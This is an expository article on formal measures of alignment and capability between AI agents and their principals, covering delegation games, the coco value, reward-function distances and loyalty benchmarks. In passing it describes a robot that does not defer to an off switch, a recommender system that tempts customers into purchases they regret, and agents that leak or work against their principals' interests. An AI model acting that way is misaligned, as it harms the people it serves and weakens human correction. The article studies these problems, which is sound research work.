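An agent whose payoff is unrelated to its principal's scores 0.29, so a score of 0.3 does not indicate partial agreement. The score is most sensitive near the top of the scale, where a fall in correlation from 1 to 0.99 lowers it as much as a fall from 0 to about −0.2.

In the example, the first car's payoff has a correlation of −0.16 with its passenger's, which gives a score of 0.24. The second car's correlation is 0.98 and its score is 0.90. The paper's own worked example measures size by the largest entry, which simplifies the arithmetic and gives scores of 0.33 and 0.83. But this breaks the second requirement, because adjusted payoffs of (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −1) would score 0 although they aren't opposites.

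The other three measures are:

- **Individual capability** is the share of the available gain that an agent secures, given what the others do. If the second car takes the autobahn, the first car can get 3 there or 2 on the beachfront. If it chooses the autobahn 90 percent of the time, it gets 2.9 on average and its capability is 0.9.
- **Collective alignment** compares each agent with an imaginary agent whose payoff is the group's total. It is 1 minus the average distance, and agents with stronger preferences count for more.
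- **Collective capability** is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best joint outcome the agents manage to close. The cars average 3 in their only equilibrium and could average 4, so a collective capability of 0.5 guarantees them 3.5 if neither makes individual mistakes.

For two agents with equally strong preferences, collective alignment follows the same formula as individual alignment. The two cars have a correlation of 0.15 and a score of 0.35. Opponents score higher when one has stronger preferences than the other. If two agents want exactly opposite things but one cares three times as much, their collective alignment is 0.25, because the total payoff mostly follows the preferences of the agent who cares more.

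### A limit on what the principals lose

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best they could have had:

loss ≤ (4*K*/*n*) × Σ *m̂*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + *r*\* × [(*w*₀ − *w*_ε) + (1 − CC)(*w*\* − *w*₀)] + *R*

The first term is the harm from misaligned agents. There are *n* principals, IAᵢ is the alignment between principal *i* and their agent, and *m̂*ᵢ is the strength of that principal's preferences. *K* is a constant that converts a distance over all outcomes into the largest possible gap at any single outcome.

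The square brackets contain what the agents lose by their own standards. *w*\* is the best average payoff they could reach, and *w*₀ is what they get in their worst equilibrium. If agents make mistakes, they may settle on something worse, *w*_ε, so *w*₀ − *w*_ε is the loss from individual incapability. The last part of the bracket is the loss from failing to cooperate, where CC is collective capability. Multiplying by *r*\* converts the agents' units into the principals'.

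The remainder *R* arises when agents weigh each other's interests differently from how their principals' interests compare. It is zero if every agent's payoff has the same scale relative to its principal's, or if the agents are fully aligned with each other.

An individual's mistakes can do far more damage in a group than alone. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game whose only equilibrium is ideal for everyone, but where agents even slightly short of full capability may end up close to the worst outcome. Once one agent plays badly, the other may gain almost nothing by playing well.

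The limit can be too loose to give a good estimate of the loss. For the two cars, with the smallest *K* that works, misalignment contributes about 2.6 and the other terms about 1.3, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 3.9. The actual loss is 2.5, and even the worst outcome in the table gives a loss of only 3.5. The theorem still shows which failures can add up to a loss.

### Loyal agents and bad outcomes

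Even if every agent wants exactly what its principal wants, the principals can do very badly. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 0.99 if both cooperate and 0.01 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 1 and leaves the other with 0. Two perfectly loyal and individually capable agents will both defect, so each principal will get 0.01 instead of the 0.99 they could have had.

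Sourbut and colleagues use the traveller's dilemma to show that this can happen even when the principals' interests are closely aligned. In a common version, an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a value from 2 to 100. It pays both the lower figure, plus 2 for whoever named it and minus 2 for the other. Each owner gains by naming 1 less than the other, until both name 2. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, and their alignment is about 0.92, yet they get 2 each when they could have had 100 each. As the number of possible claims grows, both their alignment and the share of the possible payoff they lose approach 1.

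Even loyal agents that cooperate perfectly can fail to maximise their principals' total payoff. Suppose Ann values plan X at 10 and plan Y at 0, while Ben values them at 0 and 6. Ben's agent uses Ben's numbers. Ann's agent has the same preferences as Ann but on a smaller scale, valuing the plans at 1 and 0. If the agents maximise their own total, they choose plan Y, which gives them 6 rather than 1, although plan X would have given the principals 10 rather than 6. Sourbut and colleagues prove that fully capable and individually aligned agents always reach an outcome that can't be improved for one principal without making another worse off. The agents are certain to reach the highest total only if the scales match, so the third requirement holds only with that extra condition.

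Individual alignment ignores the scale of payoffs because preferences don't determine a scale. But the principals' total payoff depends on how strongly Ann feels compared with Ben, so somebody has to make that comparison before the theorem can be applied to the total.

### Experiments with random games

Sourbut and colleagues tested the theory on randomly generated games. In the main experiment, they fixed three of the measures at 0.9 and raised the fourth from 0 to 1. At each step, they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each. The principals did better as any of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. Collective alignment capped what the principals could achieve even when everything else was ideal. The general pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes and at other fixed values,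 though the theorem's limits were looser in larger games and when the fixed values were lower.

Randomly drawn payoffs rarely resemble a traveller's dilemma, in which the players' payoffs nearly agree but there is a disastrous equilibrium. The experiments also left out strategies that involve chance, because no known method finds all the relevant equilibria in games of this size. The ranking of alignment above capability may therefore not hold for roads or markets.

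In a second set of experiments, the researchers estimated the measures from samples of play in 100 random games of each size, with up to 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, because it only requires comparing the payoffs of the outcomes that occur. To estimate capability, an observer must know what else the agents could have achieved, which agents with fixed abilities may never reveal. The observer must also watch the agents both alone and together, because an agent that plans well alone may cooperate badly.

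These estimates relied on samples that included every player's payoffs. Alignment is easy to calculate when the payoffs are known, but with real people and AI systems they are the hardest thing to find out, as designers who write proxy rewards know.

### Splitting a game into a team part and a competitive part

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split any two-player game into a team part and a competitive part. In the team part, both players get the average of their payoffs. In the competitive part, each gets half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Adding the parts gives back the original game.

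The split gives each player a coco ("cooperative-competitive") value, which is the best result in the team part plus what that player can guarantee in the competitive part. In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. One earns $3 per customer and the other $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. If they don't cooperate, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They could earn $680 between them if the more profitable vendor had the beach to itself. The best team result is therefore $340 each. In the competitive part, the more profitable vendor can guarantee a gain of $100 at the other's expense, so the values are $440 and $240. The vendors reach these values if the one at the beach earns $600 and pays the other $160.

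Kalai and Kalai show that the coco value is the only value that meets five simple conditions. For example, the players' total must be as high as possible, and giving a player an extra option must never lower that player's value. The theory requires binding agreements and side payments, and assumes that players care only about the average amount of money they receive. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) notes that the coco value is defined only for two players. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) develops a related value that matches it in two-player games.

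A prisoner's dilemma shows how differently the value and the correlation behave. Suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0:

| First player, second player | Payoffs | Team part | Competitive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
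| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The best team result is 3, and neither player can guarantee more than 0 in the competitive part, so the coco value is 3 for each player. The correlation between the payoffs is about −0.70, and the alignment score is about 0.08, close to the score for players with directly opposed payoffs.

The two approaches are linked. When both players' payoffs vary equally, as they do in this game, the alignment score is 1 minus the square root of the competitive part's share of the variation in payoffs. That share is 85 percent here. The correlation therefore measures how much of the stakes are in conflict, but it does not show that both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The coco value measures what the players could gain from an enforceable agreement, but not how much they disagree, since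 it is the same for this game as for a team game whose best outcome is worth 3 to each player.

Unlike the correlation, the coco value also depends on the units of each player's payoffs. Doubling the second player's payoffs doesn't change the correlation, but it changes the coco value to 4.5 and 5.5. This change makes sense if the payoffs are dollars and the second player has twice as much at stake, but not if the numbers only describe preferences.

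The correlation is also flawed, because it depends on which outcomes are included. Suppose each player in the dilemma can also press a button that takes 100 from both of them. Neither wants to press it, and both have the same reason as before to defect. But they now agree that five of the nine outcomes are terrible, so the alignment score rises from 0.08 to 0.98, while the coco value stays at 3.

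Sourbut and colleagues consider giving more weight to plausible outcomes, or counting only those that the players' strategies produce. They point out that this would require knowing the strategies in advance and would ignore disagreements about outcomes that don't occur. It would also mix alignment with capability, since capability affects which outcomes occur. They generally advise giving every outcome some weight, but this leaves open how much. The choice can make a large difference, as in the button example. Even with a sensible weighting, a correlation doesn't predict behaviour. In one of the off-switch examples, the robot didn't defer despite a correlation of about 0.5.

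### Distances between reward functions

Researchers in reinforcement learning face a similar problem when they compare a learned reward with the true one. A reward function can be changed in more ways than a payoff in a one-shot game without changing which policies are best. One way is potential shaping, which adjusts the rewards at each step. For example, it might add a bonus of 1 for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 1 for leaving it, which cancel out for any robot that ends where it began.

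The EPIC distance, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), removes the effects of shaping and then computes √((1 − *r*)/2), where *r* is the correlation between the rewards over a chosen set of steps. Sourbut and colleagues subtract this same quantity from 1. The 2020 paper proves that a small distance limits the regret from optimising one reward when the other is the true one.

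*STARC* (2023) argues that EPIC should limit the loss of reward relative to how much was available, which it doesn't do. Losing 5 units matters a great deal if only 6 were available and very little if a million were. A large EPIC distance also doesn't imply a large loss. *STARC* proposes distances that provide both guarantees, so that two rewards are close exactly when confusing them would do little harm in the worst case. According to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), any other distance with both guarantees must match these to within constant factors. In tests summarised by *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), the best STARC distances tracked worst-case regret only slightly better than EPIC did.

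A recent experiment suggests that closeness to a reference reward can be a poor guide to performance in practice. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) used EPIC to track rewards for simulated robots as four methods redesigned the rewards over several rounds. The rewards didn't move closer to the benchmark's own reward, and the closer ones didn't produce better robots. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on the other, although it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks. The experiment shows that robots can learn the same skill from very different rewards, so a large distance is weak evidence that a reward is bad. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers rewards that are very close.

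### Scoring what players do

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner asked on an online forum how to measure the alignment of two players in a game where each has two actions. The proposed measures differ in whether they score the game or how the players play it.

The answer Turner accepted measures one player's effect on the other. It holds Ann's action fixed, finds the best and worst payoffs Ben could give her, and scores Ben by where her actual payoff falls between them. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if Ann cooperates, Ben scores 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Ben's own payoff doesn't enter the calculation, so Ann and Ben can have different scores. One objection in the discussion was that this measures whether an action was favourable, so Ben could score 1 by helping Ann accidentally, whereas alignment is usually about what a player would tend to do across many situations.

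In a reply, the user jonasmoss scores the pair as (total payoff − lowest possible total)/(sum of each player's highest possible payoff − lowest possible total). In the dilemma, the lowest total is 2 and the players' highest payoffs add up to 10. Mutual defection therefore scores (2 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0, and mutual cooperation scores (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5.

*Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021) scores a whole game by taking the highest total payoff the players can reach together and subtracting the sum of each player's best possible payoff. The dilemma scores 6 − 10 = −4. A team game scores 0, but so does any game with an outcome that every player likes best. The game between the two passengers scores 0 because both like it best when the first car takes the beachfront and the second the autobahn, even though their payoffs have a correlation of only 0.5. This score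 and the one for pairs both add players' payoffs together, so they change if one player's units change.

### Misalignment in a population

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) measures disagreement in a mixed population of people and AI systems. For each issue, misalignment is the probability that two randomly chosen members hold conflicting goals. If a large population is split evenly among *k* incompatible goals, this probability approaches (*k* − 1)/*k*, so two goals give about 1/2 and four give about 3/4. Goals can also conflict partially, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each conflict counts for less if the members involved don't care much about the issue.

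One of their examples has a shop, a customer and the shop's recommender system. The three have similar aims when the customer reorders groceries, and misalignment is 0.09. It is 0.42 for household goods, where the recommender tempts the customer into late-night purchases that the customer regrets and the shop must refund. The average, 0.26, hides the difference between the two kinds of shopping, which is a good reason to measure each issue separately. But the researchers chose the degrees of conflict themselves, such as 0.9 between the customer and the recommender over household goods, so the formula only combines their judgements about conflict.

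Averaging over issues can also hide the one that matters most. Kierans and colleagues compare a self-driving car with a pedestrian on eight issues, from collisions to keeping an appropriate speed. If the two conflicted completely on all eight, the conflict over hitting the pedestrian would score 0.70 on its own, but their formula would give an overall misalignment of only about 0.21, because the pedestrian cares very little about most of the other issues.

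The measure also leaves out power, as Kierans and colleagues acknowledge. Every member is equally likely to be chosen, so a company that controls an assistant counts the same as one of its customers. If a million customers agree with each other and disagree with the company, misalignment is close to zero, even though the company sets the assistant's objective.

### Estimating the payoffs of language models

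To apply any of these measures to a real AI system, researchers first need to know what it values. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies, and fitted utilities to each model's answers. These utilities correctly predicted an average of 94 percent of the choices held out from the fitting. In principle, someone could correlate a model's utilities with a person's to get an alignment score. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and how the models behave, so a high score based on questionnaire answers might be a poor guide to what a model would work towards.

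*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates both a model's utilities and its beliefs, and divides the losses from its decisions between factual errors and misaligned preferences. This division resembles the distinction between capability and alignment in delegation games, and it is useful because the two problems have different remedies. A model that prescribes the wrong drug because it misjudges the diagnosis needs better information, whereas one that undervalues the patient's comfort would prescribe the wrong drug even with a perfect diagnosis. The method uses only observed behaviour, and the paper acknowledges that language models aren't fully consistent decision-makers.

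Other researchers test loyalty directly, without estimating a payoff. *Loyal Agents* (2026) lists several benchmarks from that year. One measures the trade-off between leaking a principal's information and refusing too much, another checks whether an agent that negotiates successfully also serves its user, and a third sets an agent's incentives against its principal's interests. *Loyal Agents* itself studies whether agents protect information when another party presses them for it. These tests avoid the gap between stated preferences and behaviour, but their scores depend on which situations the testers include, much as the correlation in the prisoner's dilemma depended on the button.
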